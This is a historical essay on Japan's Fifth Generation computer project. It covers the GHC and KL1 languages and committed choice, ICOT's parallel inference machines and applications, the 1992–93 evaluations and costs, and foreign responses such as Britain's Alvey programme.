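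Shapiro responded to the draft requirements for KL1 with "Too many good features." The group then narrowed its aim to finding the smallest set of additions that would turn logic programming into an expressive language for concurrent processes. In February 1984 it provisionally chose Concurrent Prolog.

Shapiro had already left backtracking out of his initial design for Concurrent Prolog, which he developed during a visit to ICOT. Körner and colleagues explain that combining backtracking with concurrency would have made the language much harder to implement. Shapiro instead used committed choice, in which the machine picks one applicable clause and never returns to try the others.

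But Concurrent Prolog was still awkward to run on many processors. The full language allowed a clause to try out values for variables before the machine had chosen that clause, so the machine had to keep several sets of values. Ueda (1990) describes a second difficulty. When the machine chose a clause, it had to publish the resulting values in one indivisible operation, and only if they were consistent with those already published. This could be slow if the variables belonged to different processors.

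In December 1984, Ueda proposed an alternative called Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). He wrote a first working version in a day and a half by adapting a compiler for Concurrent Prolog. The hardware engineers welcomed GHC, and early in 1985 ICOT adopted it as the new basis for KL1. Ueda thought its simplicity had made agreement possible.

### What committed choice gained and lost

Every clause in GHC has the form

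```
H :- guard | body
```

where H is the conclusion. Ueda (1986), in *Introduction to Guarded Horn Clauses*, sets out two rules for using it. First, the machine must match H with the goal and check the guard without giving a value to any of the goal's variables. If it can't do so yet because a value is missing, the clause waits. Second, once one or more clauses have passed this test, the machine commits to one of them and ignores the rest. Only then may the body of the chosen clause supply values to the goal. The order of the clauses has no effect, so a programmer can't write a final clause that means "otherwise" and must spell out each condition.

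One of Ueda's examples joins two lists. In it, `[A|X1]` is a list whose first item is A and whose remainder is X1, `[]` is the empty list, and `true` is a guard that sets no condition.

```
concat([A|X1], Y, Z) :- true | Z = [A|Z1], concat(X1, Y, Z1).
concat([], Y, Z)     :- true | Z = Y.
```

Given the goal `concat([1,2,3], [4,5], W)`, the machine commits to the first clause three times, moving one number into W each time. It then commits to the second clause, which attaches `[4,5]`, so W becomes `[1,2,3,4,5]`.

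After the first commitment, W is known to begin with 1, so another process waiting for W can start on that number while `concat` continues joining the lists. If the first list isn't available yet, `concat` waits until another process produces it. The processes communicate through the shared variable, so the programmer doesn't have to write separate instructions for sending, receiving or locking.

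Ueda applied the same technique to larger programs. In his sorting program, one process divides a list into small and large numbers while two others start sorting the parts before the division is complete. In another program, one process generates prime numbers, a second turns them into printing commands and a third does the printing. To print all the primes up to a million, a sequential version would first build the entire list, but the parallel version needs to store only the numbers passing between processes.

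GHC gives up Prolog's automatic search. Prolog's version of `concat` also works backwards. Given `[1,2,3,4,5]`, it finds all six ways to split the list in two. The GHC version waits for ever because its inputs never arrive. Ueda shows that a rewritten version returns only one of the six splits, which the machine picks arbitrarily.

The same thing can happen to the family program. In GHC the facts about Hana's children might become:

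```
parent(hana, Y) :- true | Y = emi.
parent(hana, Y) :- true | Y = ken.
```

Both clauses apply to the goal `parent(hana, Y)`, so the machine picks one. If it picks the second, it goes on to prove that Hana is Yui's grandparent. If it picks the first, it must then prove `parent(emi, yui)`, which matches nothing, and it can't go back to try Ken. The facts and rules still imply the right answer, but the machine may not find it.

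Ueda acknowledged that GHC was "less advantageous than Prolog for programming search problems". He considered it a lower-level language, into which a compiler could translate programs written in pure Prolog (Prolog without commands such as the cut). He had published a translation method for cases where the programmer wants every solution. The translated program collects the answers in a list, so it never needs to backtrack. This was a remedy, but the search now had to be part of the program instead of a feature of the language.

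### KL1 and the machines

Two more changes turned GHC into a language for ICOT's hardware. In mid-1985 the designers restricted guards to simple tests, such as whether one number is smaller than another. Guards in the original language could start computations of any length, which the machine had to manage as a branching tree. With the restriction, a program was a flat collection of processes. KL1 then added ways to assign processes to processors and to protect processes from one another, which an operating system needs. So programmers did not have to specify the exact order of events, but they did have to consider which processor should do what. *Introduction to KL1* (Chikayama, 1994) describes the result as the common language of all the parallel inference machines.

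While the language was still under discussion, ICOT built a sequential machine to give its researchers something to work on. The Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI) was a single-user workstation that ran KL0, much as specialised American workstations of the time ran the AI language Lisp. The first version dates from December 1983 and had 80 megabytes of memory. Its operating system, SIMPOS, was in an extended version of Prolog called ESP. ICOT produced about 100 of these machines and then, from December 1986, about 300 of a second model, PSI-II, which was roughly ten times as fast. PSI-II used a design that David Warren had worked out in 1983 for running Prolog efficiently. His scheme translates each clause in advance into a short series of simple instructions, including special ones for matching and backtracking.

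The Multi-PSI, completed in March 1988, linked 64 PSI-II processors in a two-dimensional grid and ran KL1. The final parallel inference machines followed the same general idea on a larger scale. One of them, PIM/m, had 256 processors in a grid, and the largest machine had 512.

These parallel machines ran an operating system called PIMOS, which ICOT wrote entirely in KL1. A logic language seems badly suited to this job because an operating system has to print, read the keyboard and react to events, whereas a logic program describes relations that are true or false. Most Prolog systems handled input and output through side effects, commands that act on the outside world and have no logical meaning. In the 1983 discussions Norihisa Suzuki, then at the University of Tokyo, urged ICOT to build the whole system without side effects.

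Ueda's 1986 paper shows how GHC programs can handle input and output in the same way as communication between any two processes. The program treats a terminal as another process, which reads a list of commands and carries them out in order. To print 2 and 3 on separate lines, a program gradually builds the list `[write(2), nl, write(3), nl]`, where `nl` starts a new line. To read from the keyboard, it adds the command `read(X)`, and the terminal process fills in X with whatever the user types.

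Committed choice suits operating systems well. A program can't take back a line it has already printed, so backtracking past that point would be of little use. ICOT's programmers wrote the first 44,000 lines of PIMOS, a multi-user operating system written in KL1, in half a year, and by 1992 it had grown to about 200,000. Line count is a poor measure of quality, but an operating system of this size is good evidence that KL1 was practical for parallel programming.

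### Was it still logic?

Carl Hewitt of MIT thought the project had misunderstood the relation between logic and computation. He had created Planner, an earlier AI language that competed with Kowalski's approach, and then the Actor model, which describes computation as independent processes that send each other messages. In *Guarded horn clause languages*, a paper for ICOT's 1988 conference, Hewitt and Agha (1988) asked whether such languages were "deductive and logical".

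In *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs*, Hewitt (2009) rejects Kowalski's thesis that computation is a form of deduction, arguing that the order in which messages arrive can depend on physical events that no set of premises determines. Committed choice illustrates his point. Suppose a GHC process merges the lines that two people type at two terminals, with one clause for each terminal. When a line arrives from either terminal, the process can commit to that terminal's clause. The order of the merged list depends on who types faster, so nobody could deduce it from the program.

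Hewitt also gives a mathematical argument. He describes a counter that keeps adding one until it receives a message to stop. The message always arrives, but there is no limit to how long it may take, so the counter always stops and can stop at any whole number. In a logic program, each step offers a finite number of choices, so the possible runs form a tree with finitely many branches at each point. By König's lemma, such a tree is finite if every branch ends. A logic program that always stops therefore has only finitely many possible answers, and one that can produce every whole number must also be able to run for ever.

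The proof depends on the guarantee that the message will arrive. Computer scientists call this kind of scheduling guarantee fairness, and Ueda deliberately left it out of the definition of GHC. A particular machine can still provide it, but through its scheduler rather than through the logic. Hewitt was therefore right that logic alone does not account for everything a concurrent system does.

Defenders of these languages made a more modest claim. Ueda (1986) pointed out that the bar in a GHC clause can be read as "and", which turns the clause back into an ordinary Horn clause. In a 1990 paper, he distinguished a program's logical reading, which gives the relation between input and output, from its guards, which control what information must arrive before the program can produce more. He compared this distinction with Kowalski's own slogan, "Algorithm = Logic + Control". Shapiro (1989) likewise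 maintained that concurrent logic languages preserve the logical reading of both programs and computations. In *GLP*, Shapiro (2026) states formally that, in a new language of the same family, the outcome of a run is a logical consequence of the program.

Both sides can be right, because Hewitt was asking whether logic determines each step, while Ueda and Shapiro were asking whether the results follow from the program. In the merging example, the rules don't determine the order of the list, but they allow any list the process produces. Committed choice therefore preserves the property logicians call soundness.

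KL1 gives up completeness, the ability to find every answer that follows. Prolog is not fully complete either, because it can follow an endless branch and never reach an answer on another one. But when a search in pure Prolog finishes without an answer, the user knows that none follows from the facts and rules, whereas a KL1 program can get stuck even when a clause it rejected would have led to an answer. This was a minor drawback for an operating system, but a serious one for the knowledge systems that the project had promised. Körner and colleagues, who are Prolog specialists, think the language lost an essential part of its elegance and functionality through the change.

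Four years into the project, Fuchi and Furukawa judged that they had substantially confirmed their conjecture that logic programming could connect parallel hardware with knowledge processing. The original plan put a single kernel language between the two. Ueda's later diagram of the finished project instead shows concurrent logic programming next to the parallel hardware and ordinary logic programming next to knowledge processing. To get from ordinary to concurrent logic programming, ICOT's programmers had to write the search themselves or use a compiler that generated it.

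## What Japan had built by 1992 and how it was judged

By the end of the project ICOT had built five parallel inference machines, an operating system to run them and about 20 experimental applications. The two fastest machines beat the lower of the speed targets the planners announced in 1981. ICOT had not produced the dictation typewriter, the translation system or the system for understanding pictures.

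In March 1993, as the project closed, a MITI advisory committee judged how far ICOT had met the original goals. Its *Final Evaluation Report* (1993) is the fullest comparison of results with goals. The committee had all the measurements, but it was working for the ministry that had paid for the project, and it rarely found fault.

### What the three stages delivered

In the first stage, from 1982 to 1984, ICOT wanted its PSI workstation to run logic programs about as fast as the DEC-20, a large American computer with the fastest Prolog of the time. According to Furukawa's article in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993), the first PSI reached about 35,000 LIPS and beat that target.

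In the second stage, from 1985 to 1988, the hardware went well. PSI-II ran at 330,000 LIPS in a cabinet a sixth of the size, and its processors went into the Multi-PSI. Work on language was harder. ICOT's researchers wrote trial programs that could hold a conversation about a few suitable sentences. They found that such a program also needed rules for how one sentence connects with the next, and a huge amount of background knowledge about the subject and related ones. ICOT couldn't collect that much knowledge itself, so it left the job to a Japanese institute that was compiling electronic dictionaries and to Cyc, an American project to write down encyclopedic knowledge for computers. McCarthy had noticed a similar gap when he asked who at ICOT was working on common sense.

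The same problem ended the work on speech and pictures, which the "intelligent interface" machine was meant to handle. The committee explained that treating sounds and images as knowledge, rather than just as numerical signals, would also have required a vast store of background knowledge. From the middle of the project ICOT therefore concentrated on written language and ways of representing knowledge, and it never built a complete interface system. By 1992 it had a Japanese dictionary of about 100,000 words, the vocabulary the planners had wanted for machine translation, but it had no translation system to use it.

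ICOT did not build a separate knowledge base machine either. The committee read the plan generously and counted this goal as met because the parallel inference machines had their own file systems and ran Kappa-P, a database program ICOT had written for large, irregular collections of data such as dictionaries and protein records.

In the third stage, from 1989, ICOT built five models of the parallel inference machine with different processors and connections to compare designs. PIM/p had 512 processors, PIM/m and PIM/c had 256 each, and PIM/i and PIM/k had 16 each. The five machines had 1,056 processors in total, but the largest had only about half of the planned thousand. Bibel's evaluation gives the length of their operating system, PIMOS, as about 133,000 lines, not 200,000. ICOT believed PIMOS could manage up to a million processors, but no machine of that size existed to test it on.

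### How fast the machines were

The committee gives peak speeds of 156 million LIPS for PIM/p and 153 million for PIM/m. The planners' range was 100 million to 1 billion, so both machines beat the lower figure by about half but reached less than a sixth of the upper one. Furukawa expected a machine the size of a large cabinet to reach 1 billion by about 2000.

PIM/p was about 4,500 times as fast as the first PSI. It had 512 times as many processors, and each was nearly nine times as fast. PIM/m had half as many processors as PIM/p, each about 17 times as fast as the first PSI. These comparisons are rough because the PSI ran a form of Prolog and the later machines ran KL1. Still, the gain per processor is roughly in line with DARPA's estimate for faster circuits, and parallel processing supplied most of the rest, so the planners were right to rely on it for speed.

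A peak speed assumes that every processor is always busy. An appendix to the committee's report estimates the total speed from that of a single processor, which was 300,000 to 600,000 inferences a second. Furukawa warned that practical programs might run much more slowly. Speed-up is a better guide. It is the time a program takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on many, so a perfect speed-up with 256 processors would be 256. The last column of the table is calculated from the committee's figures.

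| Program | Task | Processors | Speed-up | Share of a perfect speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGTP | Proving theorems | 256 | More than 200 | More than 78% |
| Logic simulator | Checking the design of a chip | 256 | 166 | 65% |
| HELIC-II | Finding similar court cases | 64 | About 40 | About 63% |
| GDCC | Solving non-linear equations | 16 | About 6 | About 38% |
| Wiring program | Routing the wires on a chip | 256 | 92 | 36% |
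| Protein alignment | Lining up similar protein sequences | 256 | About 85 | 33% |

On one problem, PIM/p came close to a speed-up of 500 with its 512 processors. This was a good result for 1992, especially because the work in such programs is irregular and hard to divide evenly. But a speed-up only compares a machine with one of its own processors, so it can't show whether a different computer would have done the job faster.

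The committee put the peak speed of the largest machines at about 100 times that of a general-purpose mainframe, and it judged the two chip-design programs to be about as fast as similar programs on a supercomputer. GDCC, a language in which the programmer states equations for the machine to solve, beat the rival programs on most of the benchmark problems even with one processor. On the longest problem, however, it took 443 minutes with one processor, while a rival program took 90. GDCC needed 12 processors to beat that time, finishing in 79 minutes, and with 16 it took 66.

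### What the applications could do

The most impressive application was MGTP, the Model Generation Theorem Prover. To prove a theorem, it assumes the theorem is false and works forward from that assumption and the known facts. When the conditions of a rule hold, it adds the conclusion as a new fact. If the conclusion has the form "A or B", it splits the problem into two cases and follows each one. It closes any case that leads to a contradiction, and once it has closed them all, it has proved the theorem. The cases are independent, so different processors can work on them.

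This restored some of the automatic search that KL1 had lost through committed choice. JIPDEC credits the programming technique to Fuchi, who used it in an early prover of his own. The technique works only if each new fact contains no unknowns. Furukawa thought many practical problems met this condition, including chip design, fault diagnosis and scheduling.

MGTP settled some open questions about quasigroups, which are multiplication tables where every element appears exactly once in each row and column. One of these questions took three hours on 256 processors and would have taken a month on one. Stickel (1992), an automated reasoning researcher at the Californian research institute SRI, noted in *Report on ICOT* that very few theorem provers had ever solved an open problem. Hasegawa (1994), who worked on MGTP at ICOT, wrote that sequential systems could not prove these problems at all,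 but a single processor could have solved at least one of them in a month.

MGTP's speed came only partly from the parallel hardware. The committee reported that MGTP on 256 processors was 400 to 1,000 times as fast as Otter, a leading American prover, running on a workstation. On a single processor it was already two to five times as fast. ICOT's researchers had found a way to avoid storing many intermediate results, and this method did not require a parallel machine.

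HELIC-II dealt with Japanese criminal law. Statutes are too abstract to apply directly to most cases, so the program first searched for precedents that resembled the new case and borrowed the courts' reasoning. It then applied the statutes with an extended version of MGTP and listed the ways the law might apply. Searching for precedents took more than two hours on one processor and about three minutes on 64. In the developers' tests, the program solved several problems from the national bar examination.

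This was a more serious test than the simplified cases that most legal programs of the time used. But people had to analyse the law and the precedents for HELIC-II and write them in a formal notation, including details such as a defendant's beliefs and changing intentions. The committee acknowledged that methods for representing knowledge were still too immature for a general system, and found that knowledge was harder to write down in the social sciences and humanities than in the natural sciences.

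MENDELS ZONE came closest to the 1981 aim of having computers write their own programs. Its users had to write a specification in formal logic rather than a description in ordinary language, and it checked the specification and turned it into KL1. In one trial, users wrote about 4,000 lines of specification for a system to control an industrial plant, and MENDELS ZONE produced 6,200 lines of program. The job took half as long as writing an earlier version by hand, mainly because debugging took only a twelfth as long. But the users wrote only 15% less than the programmers of the earlier version had.

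ICOT also wrote a program that played Go. The version for the sequential PSI workstation reached the level of an average amateur and came fourth in the 1992 world computer championship. The parallel version used idle processors to study other parts of the board while the main program chose its move.

### What it cost

According to JIPDEC's chart, the annual budget rose from ¥400 million in 1982 to ¥7.2 billion in 1991, then fell to ¥3.6 billion in the final year. Wikipedia's figure of 7.2 million yen for 1991 is therefore an error for 7.2 billion. The chart's annual figures add up to ¥54.05 billion, although it gives a total of ¥54.6 billion. Ishikawa's total of ¥54.15 billion is almost the same as the sum, and the committee also gives about ¥54 billion.

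The dollar figures differ more because the yen rose sharply during the project. Ishikawa converted the total at 130 yen to the dollar and got $417 million. JIPDEC used rates closer to those of the time, from 215 yen in the early years to 140 at the end, and its annual dollar figures add up to about $327 million. Newspapers in June 1992 reported $400 million, a reasonable rounding of the roughly ¥50 billion, or $388 million at Ishikawa's rate, that MITI had spent over ten years.

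Japan's electrical and electronics companies were spending roughly ¥3 trillion a year on research around 1990. Even the Fifth Generation project's largest annual budget was only about 0.25% of that. The project was a large commitment to one approach to computing, but the electronics industry's own research did not depend on it.

### The evaluation workshop of June 1992

ICOT held an evaluation workshop on 3 June 1992, during its closing conference. According to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), the guests included 21 scientists and officials from abroad, ten of whom gave ten-minute talks. The meeting was closed so that people could speak freely, and a Japanese working group would use their comments in the final evaluation. But Fuchi, who had directed the project, chaired the meeting. The guide also describes the foreign scientists as people who had "cooperated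 and encouraged" the project, and says ICOT wanted to thank them.

Many of the guests had a stake in the result. Clark, Kowalski, Robinson, Shapiro and Warren had all done work that ICOT built on. Tick (1992) disclosed in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that he had spent a year at ICOT on a grant for American visitors and had kept working with its researchers afterwards.

In his *Report* (1992), Shapiro wrote that the meeting seemed like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the officials from MITI. One after another, members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project and urged the ministry to keep ICOT open. Shapiro did not think they had coordinated their talks, and he wondered whether they might agree simply because their opinions were sensible. He joined in, arguing that the software would die without ICOT's support.

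Bibel wrote the most enthusiastic of the reports, and the most careful about its standards. He described four ways to judge a project of this size:

- An accountant would check the results against the 1981 plan. Bibel felt that ICOT had met all its core targets and dropped some less central topics for good reasons, but he considered this approach rather meaningless for basic research.
- A journalist would compare the results with what the public had expected. Bibel acknowledged that the project had a poor press abroad by 1992 and blamed exaggerated expectations.
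- An economist would look at the effect on the economy. By this standard, he wrote, the project was for the time being "a total failure", with an impact probably close to zero.
- A scientist would ask how the world differed from what it would have been without the project. Bibel chose this standard and found "an outstanding success".

Bibel's scientific standard is reasonable for research, but it is the hardest to check because nobody can know what would have happened if MITI had spent the money on something else. Some of the results he counted were solid, since ICOT had shown that one language could support an operating system, a database and a theorem prover on the same parallel machines. His claim that logic made programmers more productive "by orders of magnitude" had weaker support. The committee reported that the logic simulator took about three months of one person's work, less than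 a tenth of the usual effort for parallel software, but it did not name the projects it used for comparison.

The guests were less enthusiastic about the hardware. Shapiro reported that most speakers thought the machines mattered less than the software in the long run, and that some considered the heavy spending on them a mistake. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, wondered whether ICOT had needed to build five models. He wanted a comparison with ordinary computers to find out whether KL1 needed special hardware at all. Bibel thought specialised machines would eventually win, but conceded that nobody could yet answer the question. These doubts deserve more weight than the praise because they came from supporters who were trying to keep the project going.

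Shapiro also thought the applications had shown that the approach was practical, but not that it was better than others. He attributed this partly to the short time left for writing them, but more to the artificial setting. He thought people who need an application should develop it where they need it.

Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, also concluded that ICOT had built a working system without showing why anyone should switch to it. He worked on international relations at INRIA, the French national computing institute, and his research had been on user interfaces. This was his first direct contact with ICOT. He admired the machine and the language, but the applications impressed him less because he believed researchers elsewhere had done similar things on more conventional computers.

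Other reviewers criticised how MITI had organised the work. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, pointed out that ICOT had a fixed term and mostly temporary staff, so it could not get the most out of both science and industry. According to *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, another of the invited reports, MITI had used a framework better suited to industrial development, with milestones and hardware set in advance. The project's length and main machines were set in advance, but the detailed plans for each stage were not.

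Philip Treleaven, of University College London, looked mainly at the project's effects abroad. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he argued that its greatest influence outside Japan was on how governments organised research. Joint programmes became normal among European companies and universities that had previously had little to do with one another, an effect that did not depend on whether the machines were useful.

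### The press and later assessments

On 5 June 1992, two days after the workshop, the New York Times ran an article headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". It reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" without meeting many of its ambitious goals or producing technology that Japanese computer companies wanted. Fuchi told the paper that critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that it had failed to reach "such grand goals". Watkins reprints the article in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

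The newspaper and the workshop participants disagreed less about the facts than about the standard to apply. Bibel accepted that the economic effect was close to zero, and Tick wrote that most foreign researchers saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. The newspaper was also right that ICOT had missed many of the goals MITI announced in 1981. It was less fair in treating the offer of free software as a sign of defeat. Shapiro pointed out that the plan had always included publishing the results internationally, although the companies' lack of interest must have made it easier to decide to give the software away.

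Even bodies close to MITI gave different verdicts. The ministry's committee concluded that the project had opened up a new generation of computers and could serve as a model for national research in Japan. It also accepted that many problems had to be solved before anyone could build full-scale practical systems for knowledge information processing. In March 1993 a director of JIPDEC wrote only that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent".

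In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (1997), Odagiri and colleagues, who studied the project as economists, doubted that it could be a model for future research. They thought that pooling the different strengths of rival firms had probably mattered less than in the VLSI project. But they considered a temporary institute an effective way to bring researchers together in a country where few people changed employers. They saw the spread of knowledge beyond ICOT as the most important result.

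### The researchers and the software

Estimates of how many people the project trained depend on who is counted. Ishikawa gives about 100 young engineers, Bibel wrote of hundreds of researchers in companies and universities, and the New York Times suggested hundreds or perhaps thousands. The engineers on loan returned to their companies with experience in parallel programming and contacts abroad. The committee quotes Gilles Kahn of INRIA, who recalled that before the project Europeans could see Japanese technology but not the faces of the researchers behind it. The training and contacts were a real benefit, but none of the evaluations traced what the engineers did with their training.

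A MITI official discussed the free release of the software at the workshop's evening session. The release was generous but of limited use until the programs could run on other machines. ICOT offered a version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers, but Furukawa, in the overview that Kahaner passed on, described it as suitable for learning the language and not for running large programs. The follow-on project planned a version ten times as fast for September 1993 and one for parallel Unix machines in 1994. The project led to KLIC, which translates KL1 into C so that programs no longer needed ICOT's hardware.

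ICOT's ideas did not become central to parallel programming, although Overbeek, in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*, had thought this "likely (but far from certain)". A successor body continued work on the technology until the end of the 1998 financial year. The *FGCS Digital Archive* still offers the software, although some of it no longer runs on current computers. PIM/p and PIM/m went to the National Science Museum in Tokyo.

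## The alarm abroad and Britain's Alvey programme

Japan's plan had some of its largest effects abroad before ICOT had built any machines. In April 1983, eighteen months after the Tokyo conference, the British government promised £200 million for computing research and told Parliament that it had to respond to Japan. The plan helped British researchers and companies argue for public money, but they had wanted the money before they heard of the plan, and they spent most of it on work other than the kind Japan had planned.

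### How the 1981 conference looked from abroad

In September 1981, a month before the Tokyo conference, MITI invited the British Department of Industry to send observers. The department sent six people: its official Reay Atkinson, a scientist from a military radar laboratory, three professors and Charles Read, the bankers' research director who warned the closing panel about tools with no knowledge to put in them.

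The fullest account of what followed is Keliher's (1987) doctoral thesis, *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, based on interviews with 61 people, many of them officials and industrialists who spoke anonymously. According to the thesis, the Japanese presented the project as academic research for the good of mankind and were keen to recruit foreign academics, but did not invite foreign companies. Many people in the computer industry abroad concluded that the real aim was to make Japanese companies world leaders. Some suspected that MITI wanted to exploit foreign professors' ideas and distract attention from complaints about dumping and closed Japanese markets.

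The British observers came home convinced that Japan was serious about creating an entirely new kind of computing. They had seen a plan but no hardware, so they were judging Japan's intentions more than its technology.

Japan had offered Britain a part in the project. But ICL, the main British computer maker, had been negotiating with Fujitsu to secure its survival, and its experience suggested that collaboration would work only in narrow areas agreed between individual companies. The mission preferred to copy the Japanese method at home, with rival firms and universities working together on a national programme.

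### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning

The best-known warning in the United States was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth and that the country with the best reasoning machines would lead the world economy. They thought Japan had understood this and made a plan, while the United States had none despite having done most of the research. They proposed a national centre for knowledge technology.

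This warning was right only if reasoning machines became as important as the book predicted and Japan could build them roughly on time. Feigenbaum knew as much as anyone about what expert systems could do, but he had also helped found companies that sold the technology. The evidence for Japan's ability was mostly the plan itself and MITI's record in chips.

McCarthy's review, which warned against an Apollo-style response, was one of the critical replies. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written an early conversation program and become a critic of his own field, wrote another in the New York Review of Books. He attacked the book's claims and its enthusiasm for machines in human roles, such as a robot companion for old people. The proposed centre never opened, and DARPA's Strategic Computing programme became the main American public response.

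### MCC and ESPRIT

American companies had started to organise before the book came out. In 1982 William Norris, the head of Control Data, brought computer and chip makers together to found the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). It opened in Austin, Texas, in 1983 under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency. The member companies paid for joint research on chip packaging, software, computer design and AI. IBM did not join. American antitrust law made such cooperation risky, so Congress passed an act in 1984 to reduce the risk. MCC was also the first home of the Cyc project. ICOT left the work of collecting everyday knowledge to Cyc.

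The European programme, ESPRIT (European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology), had an earlier origin. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, conceived it in 1979 because European manufacturers were losing ground to American and Japanese firms. He gathered twelve large companies, including Siemens, Philips, Olivetti and three from Britain, and their experts planned joint research in microelectronics, software, advanced information processing, office systems and factory automation. They submitted the final proposal in May 1982. It led to a five-year programme of about £900 million, which began with a pilot year so that officials could sort out the administration.

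Treleaven credited the Japanese project with changing how governments organised research, but this is at most partly true of ESPRIT. Davignon had the idea for it in the year that Japan's study committee started work. Keliher also points to national computing programmes in France and West Germany in the 1970s. Fear of Japan may have helped ESPRIT win approval, but it did not give Europe the idea of joint research.

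### How Britain arrived at a programme

In Britain the search for money had also begun before the Tokyo conference. In 1981 Robert Kowalski and Donald Michie, two leading AI professors, were lobbying the Science and Engineering Research Council for a special programme in their field. That September, the council's engineering board proposed to cut funds for microelectronics research by 25% over five years. Laurence Clarke of GEC, Britain's largest electronics company, chaired the committee that stood to lose the money. He and David Thomas, of the council's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, decided that the best defence was to propose a large national programme that would need more money.

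The mission's report gave them a reason for one. In January 1982 Clarke chaired a four-day workshop in Abingdon, which all six members of the Tokyo mission attended. The participants proposed spending £250 million over five years with a single focus, "Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems" (IKBS). They also wanted Britain to bring its own organisations together before it considered working with Japan or the rest of Europe.

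IKBS was AI under a new name. Georghiou, who later helped evaluate the programme, recalled that academics chose the name to avoid the stigma of the Lighthill report, which had put the real benefits of AI at least 25 years away.

Atkinson's department presented the findings to company directors at a London hotel at the end of January. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, was delighted that no journalists were there, because he wanted the companies to be frank. Those present asked for a committee of inquiry, and several industrialists suggested John Alvey of British Telecom as its chairman. They knew him from his years buying equipment for the Ministry of Defence. In July another minister, John Butcher, justified the inquiry to Parliament by saying that Britain already supported the subjects that Japan called "Fifth Generation", but in a rather fragmentary way (Hansard, 1982).

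The committee's membership changed the emphasis of the Abingdon plan. The committee included people from GEC, Plessey, ICL, the chip maker Inmos and the software house Logica, along with officials and Read. It had no university member at first and invited Roger Needham of Cambridge, who had been to Tokyo, only after its first meeting. The industrialist assigned to write the section on chips told Keliher that he refused to start from scratch and used the ESPRIT draft instead.

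The committee reported in September 1982 and recommended a £350 million programme in four technologies: VLSI chips, software engineering, IKBS and the "man-machine interface", which covered speech, images, displays and ease of use. Keliher accepts the committee's description of Japan as the catalyst, but he argues that people in British industry and universities had laid the groundwork years earlier, and the sequence of events supports him.

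### Why an anti-subsidy government agreed

Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government believed the state should leave industry alone. Keith Joseph, her first industry secretary, had argued in opposition that governments could not identify "winners" in advance and that interest groups would press them to support losers. His colleagues nevertheless approved a programme for a few chosen technologies, for reasons Keliher explains.

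The government already intervened in industry more than its speeches suggested. It had rescued ICL in 1981 and put money into Inmos. By then Joseph had left the industry department, and both his successor, Patrick Jenkin, and Baker were more willing to intervene. Unemployment was high, and ministers were looking for new industries that might create jobs.

The programme's form also helped. Companies would design the research, supply many of the managers and pay part of the bill, so ministers could say they were not choosing technologies themselves. A former senior official told Keliher that the government was happy for an industry to have a strategy as long as someone else wrote it. This arrangement differed from an ordinary subsidy, but it also meant that the largest companies helped decide how to spend money they would receive.

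The Alvey report had no cost-benefit analysis, and one insider called it "slightly amateurish". Treasury officials liked to test such proposals by replacing the name of the technology with "red jelly". If the argument read just as well, the department had not explained why this technology deserved support. Yet nobody at the centre of government had the expertise to challenge the report's choice of four technologies, so the debate moved to money and management.

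The committee had wanted the government to pay 90% of the cost of industrial projects whose results would circulate widely, and 50% of the cost of others. Thatcher thought companies would be careless with research that cost them so little. Officials hoped to settle at 60%, but she insisted on "fifty or nothing". She also asked Lord Weinstock, the head of GEC, for evidence that his company and others would lend good people to the programme. A colleague persuaded him to give a helpful answer. Georghiou repeats a rumour that Weinstock talked Thatcher into supporting Alvey, but an official who was there told Keliher that Weinstock was only one of many people she consulted.

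Jenkin announced the decision on 28 April 1983, and Lord Trefgarne repeated the statement in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1983). Universities would do £50 million of research entirely at public expense. Companies would do another £300 million of research and pay half the cost, so the government would pay £200 million in total and industry £150 million. The Department of Industry would provide £110 million of the public money, the research council £50 million and the Ministry of Defence £40 million. The departments had to find the money within their existing budgets.

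Labour's Lord Bruce welcomed the government's "conversion" to public funding and complained that it had taken eight months to reply. When the Liberal Lord Avebury asked what Japan was spending, Trefgarne had no reliable figures beyond those in the Alvey report, but he was sure the amount was "fairly substantial".

In fact Alvey was the larger programme. Stansell's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* puts Alvey's five-year budget at $630 million, while Japan spent at most about $417 million on the Fifth Generation project over eleven years. The comparison is rough because Alvey's figure includes industry's contribution and a large chip programme, which Japan paid for separately. Ministers had been no less willing to cite Japan's spending as an argument when the amount was uncertain.

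### How much of the money went to intelligent machines

The table compares the Abingdon proposal and the Alvey report with the spending up to June 1987 that Keliher lists. Keliher's figures probably include money promised to projects that were still running. They are also based on the assumption that companies matched their grants exactly, which Keliher could not check.

| Area | Abingdon proposal, January 1982 (£m) | Alvey report, September 1982 (£m) | Spending to June 1987 (£m) | Share of spending |
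|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and tools for designing them | 110 | 115 | 132 | 40% |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 | 54 | 16% |
| IKBS research | 30 | 26 | 51 | 15% |
| Man-machine interface | 5 | 44 | 48 | 14% |
| Large demonstration projects | 30 | 58 | 43 | 13% |
| Communications, education and other | 45 | 39 | 5 | 2% |
| Total | 250 | 352 | 333 | 100% |

The Abingdon workshop had made IKBS the purpose of the whole programme, but the Alvey committee gave it only 7% of a larger budget and more than doubled the money for software engineering. Keliher describes this as a trade between the committee's hardware and software camps, in which the chip makers kept the largest share and the software houses almost caught up. Universities and companies later sent in so many IKBS proposals that spending on it reached twice the committee's figure, though chips still received more than two and a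 half times as much as IKBS.

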